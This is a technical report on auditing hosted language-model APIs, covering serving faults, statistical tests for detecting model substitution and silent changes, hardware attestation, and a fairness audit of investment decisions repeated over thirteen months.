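**Chat templates.** A model takes a single string of text as input. The chat template is the code that turns a list of messages and available tools into that string, with markers to show where each part begins. The model's training data used particular markers in a particular order. If a provider's template leaves one out, the model may fail to follow an instruction or use an available tool. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a report on running Kimi K2 with the serving program vLLM, advises using only versions of the model with corrected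 templates.

A similar fault can occur when the model's output is processed. Another piece of code, the parser, looks for tool calls in the model's text and passes them to the caller. If it doesn't recognise the format, a correct call reaches the auditor as ordinary text, and the harness marks it as wrong. Artificial Analysis attributes the gap between 22% and 37% to differences in how providers parse and format tool calls.

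Endpoints limit the length of both inputs and outputs. If an input is too long, an endpoint may reject it or silently drop part of it, leaving the model to answer from an incomplete document. A reasoning model may use thousands of tokens before it states its answer, so a low output limit can cut it off before it gets there. The GLM-5.2 hosts with the tightest output limits scored at most half the reference score on the hard academic questions.

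A host's advertised context limit did not reliably predict its score. Artificial Analysis lists limits from 262,000 to about 1.05 million tokens for GLM-5.2. Of the three scored hosts with the lowest limit, two reached 97% of the reference and one reached 75%. The host with the lowest score, 73%, accepted the full 1.05 million. Even the lowest limit is well above the roughly 100,000 tokens in the long-document questions.

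Output length is a better warning sign. The lowest-scoring hosts of both GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced about half as many output tokens as the reference. An auditor can check this without access to the host's systems because responses usually include a token count and the reason the model stopped.

**Numerical precision.** A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes if each weight uses 16 bits, and 35 gigabytes if each uses 4. Storing the weights in fewer bits, called quantization, therefore lets a provider use fewer chips. But it also rounds the weights more coarsely, since four bits can represent only 16 different values, and the small errors can build up over a long answer. Moonshot uses a mathematics test with long outputs partly because it shows damage from quantization that doesn't show up in short tests.

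A provider can serve a model at low precision without having degraded it. OpenAI released much of gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format, and Artificial Analysis uses that format for its reference. The auditor needs to know whether the provider's precision is lower than the developer recommends. Of the 18 GLM-5.2 hosts, 6 include their precision in the endpoint name, and the auditor has to ask the others.

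**Batching.** Even with the same weights, settings and precision, an endpoint may give different answers to the same question. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding 1,000 and 4 first gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding 4 and 4 first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

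A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. To save time, the provider processes several customers' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds the numbers. This can cause tiny rounding differences. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so these differences usually don't change the output. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the answer may then change too.

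Other customers' traffic can therefore affect an auditor's results. In the AI Ping data, traffic was lowest between 6 and 8 a.m. and highest between 3 and 4 p.m., so the typical batch may well differ between those times.

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent the same prompts to OpenAI's hosted model gpt-4o-mini 20 or 30 times each at a temperature of zero. The number of distinct answers averaged 24% of the runs, or about five to seven per prompt. For a Llama model on the researcher's own hardware, the figure was 9%. Because the two models were different, the comparison can't show how much of the variation came from hosting. Nicholson also counted any change of wording as a new answer, even if the meaning stayed the same.

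Rounding differences from batching have no obvious bias toward right or wrong answers, so averaging over repeated runs should remove most of their effect. A bad template or a low output limit causes a systematic error, which averaging does not remove.

Failed API calls can lower a model's score even when the model has not changed. Suppose a model would answer 70% of 400 questions correctly, but the endpoint returns an empty response with a success code for 20 of them, chosen by chance. If the harness marks all 20 as wrong, the expected score falls from 70% to 66.5%. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* calls bugs and instability at API providers the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for newer models. Epoch AI is a research institute that runs many such tests.

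Singh and Vempati repeated every call that failed because of a timeout, a quota or a server error, and kept any completed answer, however bad. This is the right way to measure the named model. Dropping the failed calls is riskier because timeouts are more likely on questions that need long reasoning, which tend to be the hard ones. In an audit of the service as delivered, the failures count, just as refusals do. An auditor can serve both purposes by reporting the score with repeats and the share of first attempts that failed.

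### What a result refers to

The developer's own endpoint can also vary, so testing only that endpoint isn't necessarily safer. In an audit of 400 questions, Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 would have misdirected about 3 questions at first and 64 in the worst hour. An auditor who used Anthropic's endpoint in that hour as the standard for judging Claude on another cloud could have overrated the other cloud.

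Moonshot's verifier has the same weakness, since it measures providers against a live commercial service. Artificial Analysis avoids the problem by running the weights itself and publishing the complete commands. Its reference is still only one good way to run the model, and DeepSeek's own V4 Pro endpoint scored slightly above it.

An audit result applies to a particular combination of model, provider, settings and date. "gpt-oss-120b scored 70%" leaves out the provider, settings and date. The auditor should also record the exact name of the variant. For example, the label "DeepSeek-V3/R1" in some of the charts by Li and colleagues covers four releases.

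A routing service may send each request for a model to a different provider. In the AI Ping data, 77.1% of default routing configurations chose providers by performance, such as speed. Unless the auditor fixes the provider or logs which one answered, the score will reflect a mix of providers that nobody can reproduce.

An auditor making a claim about the model in general needs results from several endpoints, and the number depends on whether the auditor wants to know the typical quality or the worst. Of the 15 gpt-oss-120b hosts, 13 scored at least 90% of the reference, so a small random sample would probably have given a fair idea of the typical host. But an auditor who tested three hosts at random would have had a 63% chance of missing both weak hosts, and testing five would have lowered that only to 43%. To say that a model is safe or accurate wherever people buy it, an auditor would have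 to test nearly all the hosts. Otherwise, the auditor would have to limit the claim to the hosts tested.

An average over hosts may also differ from what the average customer gets, because one large host may serve more people than ten small ones. Li and colleagues found that the number of providers offering a model is a poor predictor of how much people use it. If the usage figures are private, the auditor can report each host's score separately so readers can look up the one they use.

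To check a claim about the weights themselves, the auditor can run the published file, as Artificial Analysis does. This takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot's full set of checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. An auditor who can't afford that hardware could compare a few hosts with reference results published by someone else, using the same questions and settings. If the hosts' results all match the reference, a serving fault is a less likely explanation for a bad result, though the hosts could still share a fault, for instance if they all use the same faulty template.

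## Tests of whether an API serves the model it names

A provider can answer some requests with a cheaper model and still bill for the one the customer named. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the likely substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a quantized version, a fine-tuned variant or an unrelated model. Some providers might do this to save money, and others only when the named model is overloaded.

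Different language models have different probability distributions over answers, so an auditor can check for substitution by collecting many answers from the endpoint and running a hypothesis test. A single answer can't prove substitution, because almost any language model might have written it. The null hypothesis is that the endpoint's answers come from the same distribution as the named model's, and the auditor rejects it only if the observed answers would be improbable under it. The test can produce a false alarm when the provider is honest, or miss a real substitution.

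Simpler checks don't work well. When Cai and colleagues asked models what they were, the models usually gave their family and developer, but answered questions about their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A hidden system prompt telling the model that it was Llama usually defeated the check. The team also trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its own 8-bit version. These were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, although earlier work had reported about 98% accuracy for similar classifiers on unrelated models.

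### Comparing two samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave the problem its usual statistical form. The auditor collects one sample of answers from the endpoint and another from a trusted copy of the named model, using the same prompts and settings. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then computes

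distance = (average similarity within sample 1) + (average similarity within sample 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, and two answers from different sources agree at 10. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. If both samples came from the same model, the distance would be close to zero. To test whether chance could explain a distance of 4, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups, recompute the distance and repeat this a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance of 4 or more, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis that both samples came from the same model.

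Gao and colleagues tried this test on quantized models and on models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test's median power was 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests of 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. The tests accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as the named model and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from both. Eleven endpoints failed. At the 1% significance level, chance alone would produce less than one failure on average. Each audit cost under a dollar. Percy Liang, one of the paper's authors, is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine providers tested, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this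 and says that the team shared nothing with any provider before publication.

A failed test doesn't show that the provider used another model. The provider Perplexity failed on every model, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But Perplexity's answers were also less varied than those from Meta's weights, which a different sampling setting could explain.

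The power of the test also depends heavily on the model. When Cai and colleagues applied it to 8-bit versions of smaller models, the detection rate was below 20% and usually close to 5%. A test at the 5% significance level also flags about 5% of endpoints that serve the model they name, so a detection rate near 5% means the test could almost never distinguish the 8-bit versions from the originals.

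### Ranking one answer among a hundred

The method of Gao and colleagues needs several answers to each prompt, and a provider could easily notice the repetition. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the endpoint only once and take their prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT.

The auditor sends each prompt once to the endpoint and 100 times to their own copy of the named model. They score all 101 answers by how far down the named model's list of likely next tokens each chosen token was, then rank the answers by score. If the endpoint serves the named model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank, so its ranks over 100 prompts should be spread evenly. A substitute's answers tend to bunch in one part of the ranking, which a standard test of uniformity detects.

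Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that substituted from 0% to 100% of answers and averaged the test's statistical power over that range. A useless test at the 5% significance level would score 0.05, and a perfect one just under 1. The test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on hidden system prompts that switched off a model's safety training, and 0.39, 0.59 and 0.64 on 4-bit versions of three models. It scored only 0.13 on the 8-bit version of Llama and 0.049 on the 8-bit versions of both Gemma and Mistral, which means it could not detect those two. The method of Gao and colleagues did little better on the 8-bit models.

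These trials capped answers at 30 tokens, so they may have missed damage that shows only in longer answers. Even so, an auditor who finds nothing with either test has not ruled out an 8-bit version.

A missing space produced a false lead in the live tests by Zhu and colleagues. The older method of Gao and colleagues flagged Hugging Face's Mistral endpoint in every trial, while the ranking test flagged it in 19%. The endpoint was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted the text by one character and made nearly every position look different. Once Zhu's team restored the space, Gao's method flagged the endpoint in only 21% of trials.

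### Allowing for honest differences

An endpoint can differ from an auditor's copy for many harmless reasons, including the missing space. Providers also choose their own sampling defaults, system prompts and numerical precision, as the comparison of open-weight hosts showed. A test that accepts only one set-up will wrongly flag providers that serve the named model with a different one.

Mei, Tian and colleagues address this with a composite null hypothesis in *API-TAIL*, an October 2026 preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies. The auditor lists the legitimate ways of serving the model, and the null hypothesis is that the endpoint uses one of them. Gao and colleagues had done the same on a small scale with their two precisions. *API-TAIL* uses 16 to 19 configurations, covering different temperatures and sampling cutoffs, a default system prompt, penalties for repetition, and 8-bit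 and 4-bit weights.

A provider that quietly serves an 8-bit version passes API-TAIL, because the list includes low-precision weights. API-TAIL therefore avoids the problem that made the ranking test fail, but doesn't solve it. This is reasonable if the auditor wants to know whether the provider substituted a different model, but a pass is not enough to support a claim about the full-precision weights.

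**Scoring each answer.** The auditor sends, say, 200 different prompts and gets one answer to each. The auditor's own copy of the named model then reads every answer and works out how probable each token was. The surprisal of a token is −log p, where p is that probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. For an answer read at temperature T, the score is

z(T) = Σ(s − H) / √V

Here s is the surprisal of each token, H is the average surprisal at that point under the model's predicted probabilities, and V is the variance of the surprisal at each point, summed over the whole answer. The sum in the numerator runs over all the tokens. Suppose a 30-token answer has an expected total surprisal of 30 and a variance of 45, which gives a standard deviation of 6.7. An answer with a total of 36 scores (36 − 30)/6.7, or 0.9, which is ordinary. An answer with a total of 54 scores 3.6, which is very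 unusual for text generated by the model.

**Fitting the temperature.** The auditor doesn't know the provider's sampling settings. At a higher temperature, the model spreads its probability over more tokens, which raises the expected surprise of its text. The auditor tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the 200 scores sum to nearly zero.

This works because an honest provider's settings shift all the answers together, and the fitted temperature accounts for most of that shift. A substitute that handles one request in ten affects only its own answers, which have too little weight to change the temperature much. When Mei and colleagues replaced 10% of the answers in one setting, the fitted temperature rose from about 0.50 to 0.57, and many of the substitute's answers still looked odd at the new temperature. Without this step, the power fell to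 zero in three of the four main settings.

The auditor counts the odd answers, meaning those that score above 3. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about 0.3 answers in 200 would score that high. Real scores don't follow one exactly, and some legitimate settings produce more odd answers than others, so the auditor sets the limit on odd answers by experiment.

**Setting the threshold.** For each legitimate configuration, the auditor generates answers with the local copy, simulates 2,000 honest audits, and finds the number of odd answers that no more than 5% of those audits exceed. The highest of these numbers becomes the threshold, which was between 5 and 8 in the four main settings. An endpoint fails if it gives more odd answers than the threshold.

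### What API-TAIL detected

Mei and colleagues tested the method on two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. They used answers of up to 30 tokens with fixed settings, and answers of up to 400 tokens with each provider's default settings. They considered 26 endpoints honest, 17 for Qwen and 9 for Gemma. To simulate a dishonest provider, they mixed real answers from a substitute model with answers from their own copy of the named one. The main substitute for Qwen was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, and the main substitute for Gemma was a cheaper model from the same family.

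| Setting | Highest false-alarm rate | Power, 5% substituted, 200 requests | Power, 10% substituted, 200 requests | Power, 25% substituted, 200 requests | Power, 10% substituted, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short answers | 0.035 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, default settings | 0.002 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Gemma, short answers | 0.003 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
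| Gemma, default settings | 0.069 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The highest false-alarm rate for an honest endpoint was 6.9%. This is slightly more than the 5% the threshold allows for each listed configuration, so the list probably didn't quite cover that endpoint's settings. Mei and colleagues had set their limit at 10%.

The study judged which endpoints served the models they named from the providers' documentation and a short check of whether the endpoint obeyed the temperature setting. Nobody inspected the servers, so if one of the 26 endpoints had been substituting a few answers undetected, the study would have counted its passes as correct.

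Across all the substitutes tested, API-TAIL detected 10% substitution with a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 cases. The worst result came from an older model, Qwen3.6-27B, served on the developer's own platform. With default settings, API-TAIL never detected it at 10% substitution, even with 400 requests, and at 25% substitution its power was only 0.07. When another company served the same model, API-TAIL's power under the same conditions was 0.93 at 400 requests. The preprint doesn't explain the difference. This gap in detection is serious because a developer that kept serving its previous release under the new name would also be serving an older model on its own platform.

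Under the same calibration, the two earlier tests had zero power to detect 10% substitution in the short-answer settings. This comparison favours API-TAIL because TokenRhythm adapted both earlier tests to a much broader null hypothesis than their designers had used. However, Mei and colleagues fixed the configurations, thresholds and comparisons before scoring any of the collected answers, which made it harder to tune the result. The results still need confirmation from a team with no stake in the method.

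The outcome also depends on which configurations are listed as legitimate. The team knew from earlier work that Qwen's developer applies a presence penalty, one of the penalties on the list, on its own endpoint. When they removed the penalties from the list, API-TAIL flagged that endpoint in 27% of short-answer audits. An endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of those with default settings, even though the list included a default system prompt. Adding configurations reduces such false alarms but can raise the threshold, which reduces the test's power.

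When few endpoints substitute answers, most flags can be wrong even with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose 5 of 100 endpoints substitute 10% of their answers, and the test has a power of 0.69. It would flag about three of the dishonest endpoints and about five of the 95 honest ones. Repeating the audit would clear endpoints that failed by chance, but an honest endpoint with an unlisted setting would keep failing. The auditor could ask the provider for its settings, add them to the list and recalculate the threshold using the stored answers.

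An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The method also works with ordinary prompts and needs only one answer to each. After calibrating it on similar questions, an auditor could therefore apply it to the answers from the main audit without sending extra requests.

### When the weights are secret

All three tests need a trusted copy of the named model, so they don't work for closed models such as Claude or GPT. API-TAIL also needs the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary. When Mei and colleagues used only the 20 most likely tokens, the most that many APIs reveal, its power in the Qwen default setting fell from 0.69 to 0.08.

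An auditor of a closed model can still compare the endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones. This can reveal a change, but it can't show that the endpoint served the right model to begin with. If the provider had substituted another model before the first measurement and kept serving it, every later comparison would look normal.

Auditors can make this comparison for very little money where a provider offers token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and ask for one token, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary a little between identical requests because of batching and hardware differences, so the method averages the logarithm of each token's probability over one set of requests, does the same for a later set, and measures how far the averages have moved. It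 then uses random reshuffling, as Gao and colleagues do, to check whether chance could explain the movement.

In laboratory trials, it often detected the change in a model after a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at the price of GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model. On the same basis, the method of Gao and colleagues would cost $146 and a 100-question algebra exam $332, and both were less sensitive. An auditor who only repeated 50 test questions before each session would miss a change as small as one step of fine-tuning.

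Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same once published. The team asked four providers about earlier changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, but Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Nobody can confirm the 37 cases without the providers' records. The team flagged only very large jumps, so false alarms are unlikely and smaller changes probably went unnoticed.

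The method doesn't show what caused a change, because a new model, new hardware or a new system prompt can each change the probabilities. In one case, the displayed tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider had altered the code that turns tokens into text.

Few endpoints return the necessary token probabilities. When the team checked OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned them. Cai and colleagues report that in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek offered them on their own APIs, but Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock did not.

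### Detecting a change from text alone

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without the probabilities. The method uses "border inputs", prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied, so that rounding differences decide which one the model gives, even at a temperature of zero. Even a slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives only one of the two tokens.

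To find border inputs, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The auditor then sends five of them 50 times each to record the normal pattern. Each later check needs only three answers per prompt. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, all three will agree by chance a quarter of the time, so agreement on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. The probability that all five prompts do this by chance is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%.

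Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints and found border inputs on 78% of them. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. A public record confirmed one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral 3 14B.

Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. The search covered 131 endpoints and excluded any that charged more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so it provides little evidence about the most expensive closed models. The method also failed on two Bedrock endpoints for gpt-oss models because they hid the model's reasoning, which included the first token.

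An auditor who has 400 questions to ask over ten days would use these methods mainly to check that the model stayed the same. Running one of them before, during and after the audit shows roughly when a change happened, and so where to split the data. If no change appears, the auditor can report the smallest change the check would have caught. The section on margins explains how to turn that limit into a wider margin.

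### When the provider recognises the audit

All of these tests depend on the provider treating the auditor like any other customer. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could treat auditors differently. It could compare incoming prompts with known benchmark questions, then send matches to the genuine model and all other prompts to a cheaper one. It could also substitute less often when it noticed repeated prompts. The auditor's results would then reflect the named model more than the service customers receive.

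Cai and colleagues present this as a possible attack and don't claim to have caught a provider doing it. Chauvin and colleagues think it would be risky, because it could create inconsistencies that others might notice and would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That argument is stronger for a large company than for an obscure reseller.

The cheapest tests are also the easiest for a provider to recognise, because few real customers send the letter "x" every hour or repeat the same five meaningless prompts. A provider can also make such tests more expensive without singling anyone out. On 24 September 2025, the minimum answer length for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter rose from 1 token to 16, at least when Chauvin and colleagues requested token probabilities. Their monitoring needed only one token, but they don't claim that OpenAI was trying to stop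 it.

If a provider recognizes every audit request and answers it with the genuine model, but serves other users a different model, the auditor's data look exactly like data from an honest provider. The chance of detecting the substitution is then no higher than the test's false-alarm rate, however many questions the auditor asks.

Rare substitution also limits how accurate any test can be. If a provider substitutes a random share ρ of its answers, the chance that an audit of N requests contains no substituted answer is (1 − ρ)ᴺ. The false-alarm rate and the probability of a miss must therefore add up to at least that much. With 200 requests, the minimum is 13% at 1% substitution and 82% at 0.1%. To bring it below 5%, the auditor would need about 300 requests at 1% substitution and 3,000 at 0.1%. Real tests need many more because most substituted answers look normal.

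Change detection has a similar limit. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, for a border input with two tied tokens, the two error rates add up to at least 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ when an auditor collects n answers before the possible change and n after it. With three answers each time, the minimum is about 6%.

Natural-looking prompts are a partial remedy. Zhu and colleagues and Mei and colleagues both draw on real conversations for their prompts and send each prompt only once. A provider that can't tell these requests from normal traffic has to answer some of them with the cheaper model or give up the savings. But a new account that sends 200 unrelated questions in an hour may stand out whatever the questions are. Zhu and colleagues also didn't test their method against a provider that knows how it works and sends the most revealing prompts to the advertised model.

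A provider can greatly reduce a test's power by recognising only some of the auditor's requests. Suppose it substitutes another model on 10% of ordinary requests, but recognises half of the auditor's requests and always answers those with the named model. Only 5% of the auditor's requests are then substituted. For Qwen with default settings and 200 requests, that would reduce API-TAIL's power from 0.69 to 0.19.

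### Proof from the hardware

A cooperative provider can offer evidence that doesn't depend on statistics, such as a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer. According to Chauvin and colleagues, a 2024 system takes several minutes to produce such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, which is too slow for a commercial service.

A faster method uses special hardware. Some processors can run a program inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, about which program it is running. Because nobody can extract the signing key, outsiders can check that the statement came from a genuine chip.

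Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that uses this for AI audits:

1. The provider loads the encrypted weights into an enclave, and the auditor loads the encrypted questions and scoring code. Neither can see what the other has supplied.
2. The enclave computes a hash of each item, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It then runs the audit.
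3. The chip signs a statement that links the hashes to the score, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
4. The provider later serves customers from another enclave, which checks that the weights have the same hash and stops if they don't.
5. Each customer receives a signed statement with the answer, linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

Under this scheme, recognising an audit doesn't help a dishonest provider. The provider could still give customers a different model, but it couldn't produce a valid statement for that model's answers, and any customer who checked would notice. The scheme also protects secret test questions, since the auditor can have them scored without showing them to the provider. But it proves only which files ran. The audited model may still be unsafe or biased in ways that the questions didn't cover.

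The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on CPUs because their enclaves didn't support GPUs. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave. An audit that needed 400 answers of 100 tokens each would take about six hours in the enclave and just over three minutes on the GPU.

They put the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but that ratio matches their price for ordinary processors without the enclave. Their prices for the full set-up, $5.80 per 100,000 tokens against $0.12 on a graphics processor, give a ratio of about 48. They expect enclaves that work with graphics processors to reduce the overhead to about five times, but they didn't build such a version. The hardware they considered also didn't support using several graphics processors at once, which the largest models need.

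Compressing the model also lowered its score on a general knowledge exam, from 58.9% for the 16-bit version on the graphics processor to 51.4% for the 4-bit version in the enclave. The scheme lets a provider have the compressed version audited and then serve the full one, with a signed record of how one came from the other. The record would show that the two models were related, but a customer would still not know the full model's score.

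With attestation, the customer trusts the hardware maker instead of the provider. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, so the signed statement should also identify the software version, which lets customers reject versions with known faults. The prototype uses hardware made by AWS, which also sells access to AI models, so an audit of a model sold by AWS would rest on AWS's own assurance. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers so that readers can choose which one to trust. However, each additional enclave would hold a copy of the weights and the questions, and a fault in any one of them could expose both.

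## A fairness audit repeated over thirteen months

An auditor who detects a change in a hosted model still has to find out whether the change affects the conclusions of an earlier audit. The direct way is to repeat the audit. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) repeats a test of whether language models favour some start-up founders over others. It also compares what providers promise about changing and retiring their models.

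### The design

In each request, the model plays a venture capitalist. It reads a four-sentence pitch, decides whether to invest and, if so, names an amount in euros. Within each comparison, only the founder changes. Each of the 36 names suggests a gender and one of six origins, such as French or Han Chinese. Each founder studied either at an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or at a less famous one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Combining 36 names with six universities gives 216 founders. A model run consists of 25 requests for each founder, or 5,400 in total.

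On 14 September 2025, Facchini tested one model each from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the second round, exactly a year later, Facchini retested the only one of those models still available and added the successors to all four and a Claude model from Anthropic. In the third round, on 18 and 19 October 2026, six models each judged six pitches, including the original one. The three rounds took 248,400 requests.

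The results are in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual amounts. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 gave elite graduates €16,950 more on average. The standard deviation was about €36,000, so d was 0.47.

### An advantage in every model

Elite graduates received more money in all 16 runs that used the original pitch, with d between 0.17 and 0.88. In the third round, the advantage was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. All three exceptions came from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. Facchini doesn't claim that the advantage is unfair, since an investor might have economic reasons to prefer these graduates.

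Facchini concludes that the advantage belongs to a whole class of models, probably because developers train them on similar text. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than 16 out of 16 suggests, because the runs involved only ten different models. Even if those ten were a random sample, as many as 26% of similar models could lack the advantage and there would still be a 5% chance of finding it in all ten. Facchini also chose to study this advantage because it was large and common to all the models, and settled on the hypothesis after seeing data from the first two rounds. The result therefore doesn't show that biases in general persist.

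The size of the advantage changed when providers replaced their models:

| Provider | Original and successor | Cohen's d | Average advantage in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-4.1, gpt-5.6-sol | 0.37 → 0.34 | 12,966 → 24,987 |
| Google | gemini-2.0-flash, gemini-3.7-flash | 0.42 → 0.41 | 32,141 → 21,051 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.24 → 0.77 | 31,421 → 75,055 |
| Mistral | mistral-large-2411, mistral-large-2512 | 0.23 → 0.51 | 24,084 → 19,691 |

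The two measures can move in opposite directions. Mistral's d more than doubled while the advantage in euros shrank, because the new model's amounts varied much less (their standard deviation fell from €106,000 to €39,000). An auditor who reports only d, or only euros, may mislead readers about what changed.

Only DeepSeek's change in the elite advantage remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Both OpenAI models in the table answered on the same day. For the other three providers, a year passed between the two measurements, so the comparison mixes the effect of the new model with anything else that changed.

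DeepSeek's bias also changed form. The old model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its successor did so 33 points more often. Among funded founders, the gap in the amount received fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at funded founders would have reported that the bias had shrunk, although elite graduates' total advantage had more than doubled.

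### The model that kept its name

By September 2026, three of the four original models were no longer available at the endpoints where Facchini had tested them. Mistral retired mistral-large-2411 on 31 May, and Google shut down gemini-2.0-flash on 1 June. Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek-V3.1, withdrew it from its shared service on 14 May. It advises affected customers to move to a recommended replacement or a dedicated endpoint. DeepSeek-V3.1 has open weights, so an auditor could still run it elsewhere, though not as Together AI had served it.

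OpenAI still served gpt-4.1 under the identifier gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. The advantage it gave elite graduates had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37, about four fifths of its original size. Most of the fall came from the gap between Harvard and Utah, which shrank from €29,269 to €17,629. The gaps between the British universities and between the Chinese ones barely changed.

Whether this fall is statistically significant depends on what counts as one observation. It is significant if each of the 5,400 answers counts separately (p = 0.029 after correction for testing nine effects). But each name appears in 150 answers, and a quirk in how the model treats one name may affect all 150. Facchini therefore also ran a stricter test with the 36 names as the unit, which gave a corrected p-value of 0.585. That test could easily have missed a real change of this size, because even without the correction it had 80%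 power only for changes of about 0.18 or more.

The stronger evidence comes from a joint test of all nine effects, which cover elite education, gender, origin and the country of the university. If nothing had changed, an overall difference this large would turn up about 0.5% of the time. The largest shift was in the model's preference for French names over White American ones, which fell from a d of 0.30 in 2025 to zero in 2026. However, no single effect passed the stricter test, so the audit shows that the overall pattern changed but not which effects changed.

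A further test ruled out shifts of 0.20 or more in the effects of elite education and gender. Anyone relying on the 2025 audit a year later would therefore have been roughly right about those two effects, but probably wrong about the effect of French names.

The prompts can't explain the change, because the saved prompt files from both years are identical. But in 2025, Facchini did not record the model name returned with each answer, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far, so only the saved code shows that the 2025 requests went to gpt-4.1.

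### Drift or instability

A change over one year means little unless the auditor knows how much the model varies from one run to the next. Facchini ran each model only once per round on the original pitch, which is too few runs to estimate that variation. The October runs give a rough idea of it. Over those five weeks, the advantage gpt-4.1 gave elite graduates moved by 0.01, about a tenth of the change over the year. But sampling noise alone would typically move the estimate by about 0.03, so the October figure understates the variation to expect between runs.

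The effect changed more in two other models over five weeks than it did in gpt-4.1 over a year. It fell from 0.34 to 0.17 in gpt-5.6-sol and rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in Claude Fable 5.1, but only the rise passed the stricter test. Facchini used the same code and settings both times, and the model names in the responses were the same.

In Claude's October run, the first 1,080 answers took 48 minutes and the remaining 4,320 took only 18. Anthropic may have changed something between September and October, or Claude may vary this much from day to day. Several runs on different days in each round could have shown which, and the section on margins shows how to include such variation in the result.

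The effect in gpt-5.6-sol also changed within the September 2026 run, from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. Both figures fall outside the 95% interval for the whole run, 0.29 to 0.40. Estimates from half a run are noisier than those from a whole one, and the difference was not significant after correction for the 32 comparisons of this kind. Still, Facchini interprets the effect's later fall to 0.17 as instability rather than drift, which seems right.

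The choice of pitch may affect the advantage more than a year's delay does. For every model except gpt-5.6-sol, the advantage on the most favourable of the six pitches was between 1.6 and 2.7 times the advantage on the least favourable, while gpt-4.1's advantage in 2025 was about 1.3 times its advantage in 2026. The pitches always ran in the same order, so changes over time may explain part of the difference between them. All six pitches belong to one task, so the study doesn't show how quickly an audit of hiring or medical advice would go out of date.

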